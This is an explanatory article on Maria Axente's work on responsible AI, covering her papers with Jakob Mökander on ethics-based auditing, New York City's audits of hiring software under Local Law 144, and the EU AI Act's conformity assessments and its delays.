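# Maria Axente on responsible AI, ethics-based auditing and AI regulation

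## Who is Maria Axente, and what is her work about?

Maria Luciana Axente works on responsible AI, the practices an organisation uses to try to make its AI systems lawful, ethical and reliable. She is the founder and chief executive of Responsible Intelligence. Before that, she spent several years at the accounting and consulting firm PwC UK, where she led the firm's work on responsible AI and later on AI policy.

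In research she is best known for two papers from 2021, both written with Jakob Mökander, then a doctoral researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute. In *Ethics-based auditing of automated decision-making systems*, Mökander and Axente discussed how an organisation could check its software against ethical principles that go further than the law. In *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, Mökander, Axente and colleagues examined the checks that the European Commission had proposed in its draft AI Act. Both papers address the problem that a company can easily call its AI ethical, while outsiders have few ways to check whether that is true.

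### From digital consulting to AI policy

Axente came to AI ethics from business. The UK Open Multimodal AI Network's *Maria Luciana Axente*, a 2025 speaker biography, says she launched and grew ventures in Eastern Europe and the UK. Champions Speakers, which takes bookings for her talks, says she also worked in digital consulting before joining PwC, including as digital transformation lead at the IT services company Cognizant. The agency's promotional copy is the only source for her consulting work before PwC.

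Her job titles at PwC moved gradually from building AI towards governing it. *Maria Axente*, a profile by the technology festival CogX, lists her as "AI Programme Driver" and "AI for Good Lead", and says she helped set up the firm's UK centre for AI and write its AI strategy. She also helped develop PwC's Responsible AI Toolkit, a collection of methods for putting AI ethics into practice. The Multimodal AI Network's biography calls her the toolkit's architect, but this probably overstates her role, since PwC's *Bahar Sateli, Ph.D* credits Sateli, a partner at PwC Canada, with co-leading the development of the global toolkit.

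By April 2021 Axente was responsible AI and AI for good lead at PwC UK, according to the Carnegie Council's *Maria Axente* page, which features an event from that month. Jesus College, Cambridge's *Maria Luciana Axente* page describes the job as managing the deployment of responsible AI and data across the UK business, its operations and its clients.

She then became Head of AI Public Policy and Ethics. According to PwC, the role involved bringing ethical and policy considerations into the company's AI strategies and leading its part in public policy debates. She held the post in 2024, when she spoke at a business software conference. The trade publication ERP Today covered the conference in *Engineering Trust in the Heart of AI*.

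Many websites still list her at PwC, and it is hard to determine when she left. IAPP's *Maria Axente*, a profile from an association of privacy professionals, gives her PwC title and lists a talk at its 2025 UK conference. The workshop programme of the UK Open Multimodal AI Network (2025) lists her as chief executive of Responsible Intelligence on 16 September 2025. She therefore changed jobs between the 2024 conference and that September, most likely in 2025 if the IAPP profile was up to date.

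According to her UK Open Multimodal AI Network biography, Axente founded the new company to bring her expertise "directly to the leaders shaping tomorrow's AI systems". This suggests that she advises senior decision-makers, but one line of a speaker's biography is not enough to establish what mix of advice, training or auditing the company sells. Her talk at the workshop gives some idea of her current interests. It was about multimodal AI, systems that work with several kinds of data, such as text, images and sound. She argued that current governance frameworks must change to deal with the ethical problems these systems raise, and that their risks should be managed proportionately.

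### Her advisory posts

Jesus College, Cambridge lists Axente on the advisory board of the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI, her longest-standing public role. All-party groups are informal groups of UK parliamentarians who share an interest in a subject. The group is not a government body and cannot make law or policy, although CogX adds "UK Government" to its name. The board's members are outsiders who advise the parliamentarians, so the post gave Axente a chance to be heard but no formal power.

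Her role at techUK is different because techUK is the British technology industry's trade association and represents its members' interests. Jesus College lists her as vice chair of techUK's data and AI leadership committee, whereas Champions Speakers says she was elected chair.

The college also lists her in AI standards groups at the British Standards Institution, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the engineers' association IEEE. Groups like these write detailed documents specifying what developers should record, test or manage. This work is directly relevant to her research because people must agree on what to measure a system against before anyone can audit it. In 2021, Mökander and Axente observed that widely accepted standards for ethics-based audits did not yet exist.

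Axente has advised NATO, according to the UK Open Multimodal AI Network. Champions Speakers identifies the NATO body as the Advisory Group on Emerging and Disruptive Technologies. The network's biography says she has also advised OECD.AI, the AI policy arm of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and UNICEF, on children and AI. She is a Senior Research Associate at the Intellectual Forum of Jesus College, Cambridge, where she studies the effects of AI on society and how to govern it.

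She is also a co-editor of the book *Human-Centered AI: A Multidisciplinary Perspective for Policy-Makers, Auditors, and Users*, which is aimed at largely the same readers as her other work. She shares responsibility for the book's overall shape, but the arguments in each chapter belong to whoever wrote it, so the book is a weaker guide to her own opinions than her papers and talks.

### Many principles, little practice

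Mökander and Axente see the shrinking room for ethical deliberation as the most pressing problem with automated decisions, because norms that people used to interpret case by case are now built into software. A loan officer can stop and ask whether a rule suits a particular applicant, which software usually cannot do.

Mökander and Axente call such a program an automated decision-making system, meaning software that learns from data and makes judgements with little or no human intervention. Their examples include diagnosing illness and issuing loans and credit cards. These systems may use anything from a decision tree, which sorts cases through branching questions, to a deep neural network. Most other writers would say "AI system", and Mökander and Axente say the choice of term does not matter.

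They saw two further difficulties that made the matter urgent. Engineers had become better at building these systems than at finding out whether they were reliable. And when a system keeps updating its own decision rules after release, it is hard to say who should be held responsible for the harm it does.

Governments, companies, research institutes and charities responded by publishing principles. In 2019 alone, the IEEE published *Ethically Aligned Design*, a European Commission expert group published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, and the OECD adopted a recommendation on AI. The documents tended to agree. Mökander and Axente call them a step in the right direction, but doubt that they change much by themselves. Adoption was voluntary, and companies had neither strong incentives to adopt the principles nor useful tools for turning them into instructions for developers. Citing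 2018 work by McNamara and colleagues, they add that codes of conduct do little on their own to change how individuals behave.

The principles can also conflict, and there is no general rule for choosing between them. In lending, for example, a bank might think it fair to approve the same share of applicants from two neighbourhoods, or to approve everyone whose predicted chance of repaying exceeds a fixed level. If the predictions differ on average between the neighbourhoods, the bank will usually have to give up one of these aims. A document that lists "fairness" as a principle leaves the choice to whoever writes the code. Axente made the same point in 2024 when, according to ERP Today, she described engineers at Microsoft who hesitated to pick a definition of fairness and asked, "Who are we to decide?" She answered that engineers are essential for the technical work but that the organisation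 has to set the ethical boundaries.

Some philosophers think this sort of criticism asks too much of machines. Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2018 that people hold automated systems to unrealistically high standards, given that the alternative is human judgement, which is subject to prejudice, fatigue and hunger. Mökander and Axente accept that the objection has some force and that software may sometimes decide more fairly than people do, but they treat matching human performance as a minimum. A system may have to do better than people to make up for unwelcome side effects and unforeseen threats. Their reply seems most convincing where one system takes over the work of many people, because a flawed program can repeat the same mistake across all loan applicants, while a tired loan officer misjudges only a few.

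### Audits and assurance

Axente and her co-authors see auditing as a way to put ethical principles into practice. An audit is a structured check of the past or present behaviour of an entity, such as a person, a department or a piece of software, against a stated baseline. It has to produce evidence that someone followed a code of conduct, whereas publishing the code only states an intention. The idea comes from older fields such as financial accounting, where audits have long helped investors trust figures they cannot check themselves.

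AI assurance is broader than auditing. It covers all the methods for measuring, evaluating and communicating whether people can trust an AI system, including audits, certification and algorithmic impact assessments, which study the effects a system is likely to have on people. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an advisory body to the UK government, divided assurance into comparing a system with an existing standard and investigating open-ended questions about how the system behaves. Koshiyama and colleagues, whom Mökander and Axente cite, use "assurance" more narrowly, for the step at which someone declares that a system conforms to a standard.

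Suppose a bank uses software to decide on personal loans. The baseline is the bank's promise to its customers that where they live will not count against them.

In an internal audit, the bank's own staff do the checking. They can read the design documents, ask the developers why they chose certain data, and look for information that stands in for an address, such as the branch a customer uses. They can do this before launch, while the design is still easy to change. But auditors and developers work for the same employer, which raises the risk of collusion. To reduce that risk, Mökander and Axente want even internal auditors to work outside the normal chain of command, so that the bank's head of lending, for example, can't tell them what to find.

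In an external audit, an outside organisation checks the bank's systems. Its verdict carries more weight with customers because the bank isn't assessing itself, and formal certification typically requires an outside auditor for the same reason. But as Mökander and colleagues point out, external auditors lack access to much of what happens inside the company, so they have limited influence on how it designs its systems. Both kinds of audit are useful, because internal auditors are better placed to prevent the problem and external auditors to persuade others that the bank has dealt with it.

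People also want audits for different reasons, and both papers draw on a typology by Brown and colleagues to distinguish them. The regulator wants to know whether the loan software is legal, the bank wants to protect its reputation, and customers, investors and civil rights groups are deciding how to deal with the bank. Mökander and Axente propose ethics-based auditing, which is voluntary and tests a system against ethical principles that go beyond legal requirements. They treat it mainly as a tool for organisations like the bank.

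### Policy adviser and employee of an assurance firm

PwC is itself a possible outside auditor. Mökander and Axente name it, along with EY, KPMG and Deloitte, among the professional services firms that were developing assurance-like frameworks to help clients verify claims about their systems. Axente advised on public policy about AI while working for PwC, which gave her a close view of how companies make decisions, but her employer also had a commercial interest in the subject because it sells help with checking AI.

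Both 2021 papers list Axente under the parliamentary group rather than PwC. The affiliation is accurate, since she sat on the group's advisory board, but it does not make the papers statements by the group or by Parliament. She was also working at PwC UK in the same period. The Carnegie Council's page lists her there in connection with its April 2021 event, and the authors submitted the papers in June and August of that year.

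The declarations of interest in the two papers differ. The auditing paper, in *AI & Society*, states that Axente "works for a professional services company that helps clients manage technology-related risks", without naming the company. The AI Act paper, in *Minds and Machines*, declares no conflict of interest. *AI & Society* accepted the paper with the fuller statement in September 2021, a month before *Minds and Machines* accepted the other, so the difference is not evidence of concealment. Mökander also had company funding, through a Google-funded fellowship for the auditing paper and a doctoral studentship from the drug maker AstraZeneca for the AI Act paper.

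Her employment at PwC is relevant because the auditing paper recommends that policymakers create incentives for voluntary audits, which firms like PwC could carry out. The paper also calls for an independent body to oversee these audits and warns companies against using them as an excuse to delay necessary legislation. Those two positions don't obviously protect a market for audits, and the paper's arguments should be judged on their merits regardless of her employer.

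Mökander was the main author of both papers. For the auditing paper, he developed the concept, did the analysis and wrote the first draft, while Axente contributed validation, review and editing. For the AI Act paper, Axente contributed equally with the legal scholar Federico Casolari of the University of Bologna and the philosopher Luciano Floridi of Oxford. As a co-author, she shares responsibility for the conclusions of both papers, but her talks and interviews are a better source for the views that are distinctly hers.

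## What is ethics-based auditing, and does it work?

Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021) defined ethics-based auditing in a paper subtitled *Nature, Scope, and Limitations*, which Axente did not co-write. A few months later, in *AI & Society*, Mökander and Axente examined how an organisation could do it. They describe the conditions under which an auditing procedure might work, but they do not offer one that an auditor could follow, and they report no trial. Evidence on whether such audits work has come since, mostly from New York.

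### Soft but formal

Mökander and Axente call these audits "soft" yet "formal". Soft governance, such as guidelines and codes of conduct, leaves room for judgement, while hard governance consists of binding rules that someone enforces, such as a law that bans software from a certain use. They also count taxes as soft, which is odd because taxes are compulsory. Formal governance is whatever an organisation officially states, communicates and enforces, while informal governance is its culture, the unwritten beliefs and habits that guide people. Laws are always formal, but so are a company's budget, code of conduct and criteria for bonuses.

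An ethics-based audit is a management tool, like a budget or bonus criteria. No law requires a company to hold one, and the auditor cannot order the company to withdraw a product. But the company writes down a baseline, follows a set process and keeps a record.

Mökander and Axente therefore expect the auditor mainly to get people to think about ethical choices while they can still change the system. The auditor also makes sure the company has enough documentation to answer a regulator, or a customer whom the software has turned down. They do not want audits to replace the law, but they argue that a decision can deserve scrutiny even when it is legal, and they saw room for voluntary audits alongside the EU's draft AI Act.

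### Auditing the organisation as well as the software

Mökander and Axente treat software as one part of a sociotechnical system, which also includes the people who build and use it and the organisation they work for, so they don't think an auditor can judge a system from its code alone. Citing a 2011 book by the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, they say that most serious errors come from flawed requirements rather than coding mistakes. A requirement is a statement of what the software should do, and the most common flaw is an omission. For example, if a bank asks for a program that minimises defaults and never mentions neighbourhoods, its developers can write flawless code that still shuts out a whole district, and an auditor who looked only for bugs would find nothing wrong.

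Leveson's book covers safety engineering in general, so it is weaker evidence about self-learning software than the paper's wording suggests. The bank example still shows why the claim is plausible.

The paper distinguishes three ways of examining a system. A functionality audit looks at the reasons behind its decisions, such as why the bank's program turned down a particular applicant. A code audit reviews the source code. An impact audit looks at how the decisions affect people, including how severe and common the effects are. Mökander and Axente think an auditor can combine all three, but that a system that keeps learning after release needs at least some continuous impact auditing, because earlier findings may no longer describe it.

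They then list eleven intervention points, the moments at which a decision can change how a system behaves.

| Intervention point | What people should discuss and document |
|---|---|
| 1. Value and vision statements | Whether they are public, and how the system's behaviour reflects them |
| 2. Principles and codes of conduct | How they become practical guidance |
| 3. Ethics boards and review committees | How staff escalate problems, handle conflicts and set precedents |
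| 4. Stakeholder consultation | How the people affected see the system's impact |
| 5. Education and training | Whether training covers ethics, and what tools staff have |
| 6. Performance criteria and incentives | What behaviour the company rewards, and whether it fits the stated values |
| 7. Reporting channels | How whistleblowers can speak up without a culture of blame |
| 8. Product development | Which trade-offs the designers made and why, and the risks of intended and unintended uses |
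| 9. Deployment and redesign | Whether there was a pilot, and how monitoring and consultation feed into redesign |
| 10. Periodic audits | Whether existing audits cover ethics, and how the company records decisions |
| 11. Monitoring of outputs | Whether anything raises an alert or intervenes when decisions leave a preset tolerance |

Most of these already exist in large companies, so Mökander and Axente say that an audit should check and connect them, and need not add a new layer of management.

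They argue that an audit gives managers a basis for holding individuals to the code of conduct. The auditor also compares what the company rewards with what it says it values. If a bank promises responsible lending but pays bonuses for the number of loans, the auditor should report the mismatch. The audit itself can also change incentives, because people are more likely to follow a norm when they expect someone to notice a breach.

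Output monitoring depends on feedback. Customers need a way to question and appeal a decision, which also gives the company a chance to explain itself. Developers need technical feedback that helps them trace a problem to the data, the design or the way staff use the results.

### A lending example

Suppose a lender promises that neither of two groups will have an approval rate below 80% of the other's. It approves 60 of 100 applicants in group A and 42 of 100 in group B. Group B's approval rate is 70% of group A's, so the monitoring software raises an alert.

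The lender's staff then look at who would have repaid. In group A, 80 of the 100 applicants would repay, and in group B 56 would, including everyone the lender approved. The lender therefore approved 60 of those 80 and 42 of those 56, which is 75% in both cases. The system fails the test of similar approval rates, known as demographic parity, but passes the test of equal treatment for people who would repay, known as equality of opportunity.

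The lender could meet its promise by approving 48 people in group B. But then about 86% of the good applicants in group B would get a loan, compared with 75% in group A, and the system would fail the second test. Mökander and Axente describe such definitions of fairness as mutually exclusive. That is slightly too strong, because a system can pass both tests if the two groups repay at the same rate.

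An auditor can calculate both figures and check which one the lender promised to meet, but can't settle which promise the lender should have made. Mökander and Axente accept this. They call it a political question and say companies should be free to make trade-offs they can justify within the law. Real lenders also never find out whether the people they turned down would have repaid, so the second test relies on an estimate, which an auditor would also have to check.

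### What they ask of governments

The paper makes eight recommendations to policymakers. Several would make audits easier to run and compare: working definitions of the systems that need auditing, standard metrics and reporting formats, and forums for sharing methods and past failures. Governments could also give guidance on conflicts between values, including the choice between definitions of fairness. They could offer companies tax breaks or public recognition for taking part. Regulators could penalise companies that publish misleading results. Political leaders could set an example by auditing public sector systems and including ethical criteria in procurement.

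The remaining recommendation, an independent oversight body, is the most important, because without it nobody would oversee the auditors. The body would authorise organisations to carry out ethics-based audits or issue certificates, and it would inspect and approve the audit procedures. The legal scholar Andrew Tutt had proposed a body that approves individual systems, but this one would not necessarily do so. Mökander and Axente suggest using the institutions that the EU planned for its AI Act, or giving more powers to existing regulators in each industry. They argue that an audit procedure is only as good as the institution behind it, and that private firms should not take over the courts' responsibility for enforcing the law.

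This division of labour seems sensible, since a small public body could hardly examine every lending program in Europe. But it means the body could approve a sound procedure and never learn that an auditor had applied it badly. To find out, it would have to reopen some finished audits, and the paper doesn't say how often it should.

### Companies that only want to look ethical

Mökander and Axente acknowledge that companies can misuse ethics-based auditing, and they borrow three warnings from Floridi. Ethics shopping means picking whichever principles justify what the company already does. The lender would be doing this if it switched to equality of opportunity only after seeing its approval figures. Ethics bluewashing means making unsubstantiated claims about how ethical a company or system is, and ethics lobbying means using self-governance to delay or avoid necessary laws. A company can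 also deceive the auditor by withholding information or temporarily changing how the system behaves. Even if the auditor finds a flaw, the people with the power to fix it may refuse.

They reply that audits push companies to state their principles publicly, which makes ethics shopping harder. An independent auditor and published results reduce the risk of bluewashing. They warn about lobbying but say little else about it. They propose that companies that publish misleading information be fined or even lose their licence to operate in a sector. They compare this to food labelling, where sellers don't have to offer vegetarian food but may not label meat as vegetarian.

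Most of these replies assume that the company publishes its principles and results and hires someone independent. Under a voluntary scheme, the company decides whether to do any of that, and a company that only wants to look ethical has every reason not to. Mökander and Axente come close to conceding this when they say that audits can help organisations that "genuinely seek to adhere" to ethics guidelines. The fines are a better answer because they would apply whether or not the company means well. But fines are hard governance, so ethics-based auditing, a soft mechanism, seems to need legal backing.

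### Can one auditor both advise and judge?

Mökander and Axente want the auditor to help a company's staff ask the right questions and also to verify the company's claims independently. It isn't obvious that one person can do both. If an auditor persuades the lender to adopt equality of opportunity as its standard and then certifies that the lender has met it, the auditor is partly assessing their own work.

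Practitioners disagree about whether auditors should also advise the companies they audit. Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in New York City's audits of hiring software. One said a good audit depended on working closely with clients to improve how they managed their data. Two others refused to call themselves auditors because they thought an auditor must not give advice, and they also found advisory work more lucrative than audits. Two interviewees pointed to financial auditing, where the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 bars independent auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit.

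The simplest solution is to split the job. An internal auditor or a paid adviser could help the lender think through its choices, and an outside firm that had given no advice could judge the result. Mökander and Axente see different kinds of audit as complementary, which is compatible with this split, but they don't insist on it. They probably should have, because large professional services firms can sell both the advice and the audit.

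### A year inside AstraZeneca

The closest thing to a trial is *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, a case study that Mökander and Floridi published in 2022. For twelve months they observed AstraZeneca, which funded Mökander's doctorate, as it prepared for and underwent an ethics-based audit. The main difficulties, familiar ones for a large company, were applying the same standards across decentralised units, deciding what the audit should cover, communicating the change to staff and measuring actual outcomes.

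This supports the view that auditing is largely an organisational task, and shows that a multinational can complete such an audit. There was no comparison company and outcomes were hard to measure, so it doesn't show that the audit made any system fairer or safer.

### Evidence from New York

Most of the numbers come from New York City, where Local Law 144 has required a narrow kind of audit since July 2023. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page, employers may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if it has had a bias audit within the past year, and they must publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

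These audits differ from ethics-based audits because the law requires them, they cover only sex and race or ethnicity, and the auditor need not look at training, incentives or anything else inside the company. But the law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a very poor result and keep using the tool. Like Mökander and Axente, the city's lawmakers were relying on independent checks and public scrutiny to improve behaviour. New York is a fairly favourable test of that idea, because employers who ignore the law risk fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day, which no voluntary scheme would impose.

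The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio by dividing one group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group, as in the lending example. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, not the legal definition of discrimination.

Few employers published anything. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for audits by 391 employers in autumn 2023. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Of the 26 that answered follow-up emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use "null compliance" to mean that outsiders can't tell whether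 an employer that published nothing is breaking the law or has nothing to audit. Their sample came largely from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the rate could differ elsewhere in the job market.

The results that employers published looked good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.80. Selective publication is a likely reason, since several audit providers said in interviews that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. A federal regulator or a rejected candidate's lawyer could use a poor result against the employer, and companies that volunteer for an ethics-based audit would be similarly tempted to withhold poor results.

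*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers a larger collection, and its results look worse. It includes all 116 audits the team could find up to early November 2024, and 53% of them contained at least one ratio below 0.80. The two findings are compatible because an audit can report many ratios, and a single one below 0.80 places it in the 53%.

In 83% of the audits, race or sex information was missing for some applicants. In the lending example, suppose 20 more people had applied without stating their group, and all of them belonged to group B. Group B's approval rate could be as low as 42 out of 120 (35%) if the lender rejected them all, or as high as 62 out of 120 (about 52%) if it approved them all. The ratio to group A's 60% could then be anything from 0.58 to 0.86, so nobody could say whether the lender had met its promise. Gerchick and colleagues did this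 calculation for the audits that disclosed how much data was missing, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.80. They accept that the missing people are unlikely to all come from one group. If the missing applicants resembled the others, the figure would fall to 28%.

The rules also leave it largely to auditors to decide how they get access to a tool, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it, as Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Gerchick and colleagues found audits that relied on randomly generated scores for made-up applicants, which cannot show how the tool treats real ones.

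The official measure can hide bias even when the auditor is honest. For tools that score candidates, the law compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Filippi and colleagues (2023) showed in *Local Law 144* that this can miss differences elsewhere in the range. Two groups might have equal shares above the median while one has hardly anyone in the top tenth, and an employer who interviews only the top tenth would then exclude almost all of that group. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for merging data from different positions and even different employers. A tool that favoured men for one job and women for another could look balanced in the merged data. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who work for a firm that sells software for these audits, also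 list metrics and data reliability among the problems they met.

Official oversight did not make up for these weaknesses. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that city officials had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential cases. When they made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% never reached the right department.

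Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the city agency accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to look for violations proactively, saying it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. That isn't very reassuring, since the Comptroller had just shown that the agency's reviews missed problems. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement.

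New York's law left out much of what Mökander and Axente recommended. It had no standard reporting format and no body to approve audit procedures, and its definition let employers exempt themselves. The city's experience therefore doesn't refute their proposals, and it strengthens their case for an oversight body. But it counts against their hope that companies will volunteer for audits. If employers who faced fines mostly published nothing, tax breaks and good publicity are unlikely to do much better, except with companies that expect a flattering result.

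The evidence is better for Mökander and Axente's claim that audits can start people thinking. Some of Groves and colleagues' interviewees said that the law had led clients to adopt wider responsible AI practices, and one said that the audits had given a client's staff a shared language for discussing AI. These interviewees sell such services, and nobody measured whether applicants benefited. Still, they described the effect that Mökander and Axente predicted, even under a law that required little more than a table of ratios.

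Later research on auditing also supports their wish to look beyond the software. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), written by people who carry out audits under the New York law, treats checks on governance and risk assessment as prerequisites for a rigorous bias test. It also turns the law's requirements into specific criteria, a practical step missing from the 2021 paper. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) points out that audits concentrate on high-stakes uses such as hiring, and that researchers have put less effort into discovering harms nobody has listed yet. Better criteria won't solve this problem, and an ethics-based audit can miss the same kind of harm if it only tests a system against principles the company has already chosen. Auditors are most likely to learn about these harms by consulting the people affected, which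 is the fourth point in Mökander and Axente's table.

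## What has she argued about AI auditing and regulation in the EU and the UK?

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI Act that would cover every industry, unlike New York's law, which requires one narrow test of one kind of software. Axente examined the draft with Mökander and two other co-authors in *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*. The draft mentioned audits only a few times, mostly in its annexes, but the four co-authors read it as a plan for a Europe-wide auditing system, "albeit in other words". They urged lawmakers to say so openly and to use what auditors had already learned about making checks reliable.

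They supported the proposal overall because it regulated AI according to its use. The draft banned a few uses, such as general-purpose social scoring, and left most software alone apart from some transparency rules. Its strictest obligations applied to high-risk systems, including software for recruitment, school admissions and credit scoring. Most of these obligations fell on the provider, the organisation that develops the system and puts it on the market.

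### Conformity assessments as audits

Before selling a high-risk system in the EU, the provider has to complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider then signs a declaration and adds the CE marking, the symbol manufacturers already put on toys and electrical goods.

When AI is part of a product that already needs outside safety approval, such as a medical device, the organisation that checks the product also checks the AI. This is an external audit. Mökander and colleagues noted that the draft gave little guidance on how each sector should carry it out.

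"Stand-alone" systems, which are not part of such a product, can go through an assessment based on internal control, which amounts to an internal audit. If a software company sells a credit-scoring program to banks, for example, its own staff check its quality management system (its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring software) and compare the program's technical documentation with the legal requirements. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces these steps from the final Act.

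Some stand-alone systems go to a notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has designated to assess them. It examines the same procedures and documents, issues a certificate if they meet the requirements, and returns for periodic audits. A national authority vets the notified bodies but does not assess systems itself. Mökander and colleagues compared this route to an external audit and remarked that "auditing bodies" would have been an equally good name. The national authority's role resembles that of the oversight body Mökander and Axente wanted for ethics-based audits.

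After the sale, the provider must follow a post-market monitoring plan for as long as the system is in use. It must report serious incidents within 15 days of learning about them, and fix or withdraw a system that no longer complies. Mökander and colleagues compared this to continuous auditing and considered it especially important for systems that keep learning, because it adds a check on how the system's decisions affect people.

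This is difficult because the provider often doesn't run the system. If a recession changes who applies for loans and a credit-scoring program starts rejecting people who would repay, the evidence is in the banks' records, so the software company can only find the problem if the banks cooperate.

### When may a provider check itself?

Mökander and colleagues misdescribed this part of the draft, making it look stricter than it was. They wrote that the provider of a stand-alone system could do its own assessment only if the system fully complied with the requirements, and had to involve a notified body if the system complied only partly or if harmonised standards did not yet exist. They complained that this was circular, since nobody can know whether a system complies before assessing it.

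Article 43 of the draft, which accompanied the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2021), avoided the puzzle. It offered a choice only to providers of biometric identification systems, such as software that recognises faces in a crowd. They could assess themselves if they had applied harmonised standards, which are technical specifications that the EU accepts as a way of meeting the law. A company knows in advance whether it has followed a published standard. For the other stand-alone systems, including hiring and credit software, the draft prescribed internal control without notified bodies.

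Mökander and colleagues write that the credit-scoring company would have needed an outside assessor until standards existed, but the draft Act never required one. Elsewhere in the paper, they correctly say that providers themselves would check most high-risk systems. The adopted Act keeps this arrangement. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), lawmakers confirmed that biometric systems are currently the only stand-alone systems that involve notified bodies. The Commission can extend outside assessment to others later.

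The paper's preprint also lists the maximum fine for a banned use as 30,000 euros or 6% of turnover, but the correct figure was 30 million euros, as Arthur Cox's *The EU's New Regulation on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported. This was clearly a slip, because the preprint lists a 10 million euro fine for the lesser offence of misleading the authorities. The adopted Act raised the maximum to 35 million euros or 7% of turnover.

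### Seven areas that needed clearer rules

Mökander and colleagues listed seven weaknesses in the draft. Lawmakers have dealt with some of them in the 2024 Act and in the July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Area | Concern in 2021 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Level of detail | Requirements too abstract to audit, such as data "free of errors" | Softer wording on data, but most technical standards are unfinished |
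| Scope | A very broad definition of AI, and a fixed list of high-risk uses that omitted insurance pricing | A new definition with official guidelines; the list includes life and health insurance |
| Precision | Vague terms, such as "subliminal techniques" that distort behaviour | The ban requires significant harm, and official guidelines give examples |
| Procedure | No minimum period for keeping a system's logs, and no interval for periodic audits | Providers must generally keep logs for at least six months; there is still no audit interval |
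| Institutions | Too much Commission control over the European AI Board, and nobody to check voluntary codes | A member state's representative chairs the Board; still nobody has to check the codes |
| Conflicting values | No help in choosing between accuracy and privacy, or between definitions of fairness | The Act still leaves these choices largely to companies |
| Checks and balances | Providers assess themselves and publish little about how they do it | Self-assessment remains the norm for stand-alone systems |

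The draft required a provider to report an incident once it had established a causal link between its system and the incident, or when such a link was reasonably likely. One of Mökander and colleagues' complaints about precision was therefore unfair. They objected that a provider had to establish the link before reporting, which can be very hard.

Mökander and colleagues objected much more strongly to the data rules. The draft required training, validation and testing data to be relevant, representative, free of errors and complete. If the credit-scoring company trains its program on 100,000 old loan records, some of them will contain a mistyped income, and no auditor could prove that the data were free of errors. They warned that companies treat impossible rules as a box-ticking exercise. JD Supra's *Proposed AI Regulation* pointed out that the draft put breaches of the data rules in the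 top band of fines, alongside banned practices.

Article 10 of the final law, the Council of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), requires data to be free of errors and complete "to the best extent possible", given the system's purpose. A company can meet that requirement, but its auditor still needs to know how many errors, such as mistyped incomes, are too many. The Act leaves such details to the harmonised standards.

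Those standards are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked for them in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025. The standards organisations missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

The European Union gave the missing standards as a main reason for postponing the high-risk rules, along with delays in setting up national authorities. The rules for stand-alone systems will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The 2021 paper had argued that audits need a realistic benchmark and that Europe did not yet have the auditing system the Act relied on. Both problems were still delaying the law five years later, which supports the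 paper's argument.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the 2026 changes are mostly cosmetic and only buy time. Mökander and colleagues were more worried about vague demands than heavy ones. Extra time could fix the vagueness if the standards organisations finish their work, but it would not reduce the demands that Raposo considers excessive.

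The postponement will also have a lasting effect, because if the company starts selling its credit-scoring program before December 2027, it can keep selling the same model without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. Mökander and colleagues had complained that the draft did not explain which changes would count as significant. The 2026 amendments make clear that the exemption covers a whole type and model, including copies sold later, which lets companies sell unassessed software for longer.

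### Who checks the providers?

The Commission defended self-assessment in 2021, arguing that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop and that providers could best intervene early in a system's design. Mökander and colleagues saw the logic but wanted stronger safeguards because a company can cheat. They cited Volkswagen, which installed software that manipulated its diesel cars' exhaust gases during tests. They suggested making providers publish more about their assessments, including the trade-offs, or subjecting their quality management systems to ad hoc independent audits.

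Lawmakers have since adopted a limited version of those audits. The 2026 amendments put the Commission's AI Office in charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model, and of systems within very large online platforms and search engines. The office can enter business premises, examine records and appoint independent auditors. These powers could apply to a technology company that sells a hiring tool built on its own language model. The credit-scoring company has no such model, so a national authority would supervise it.

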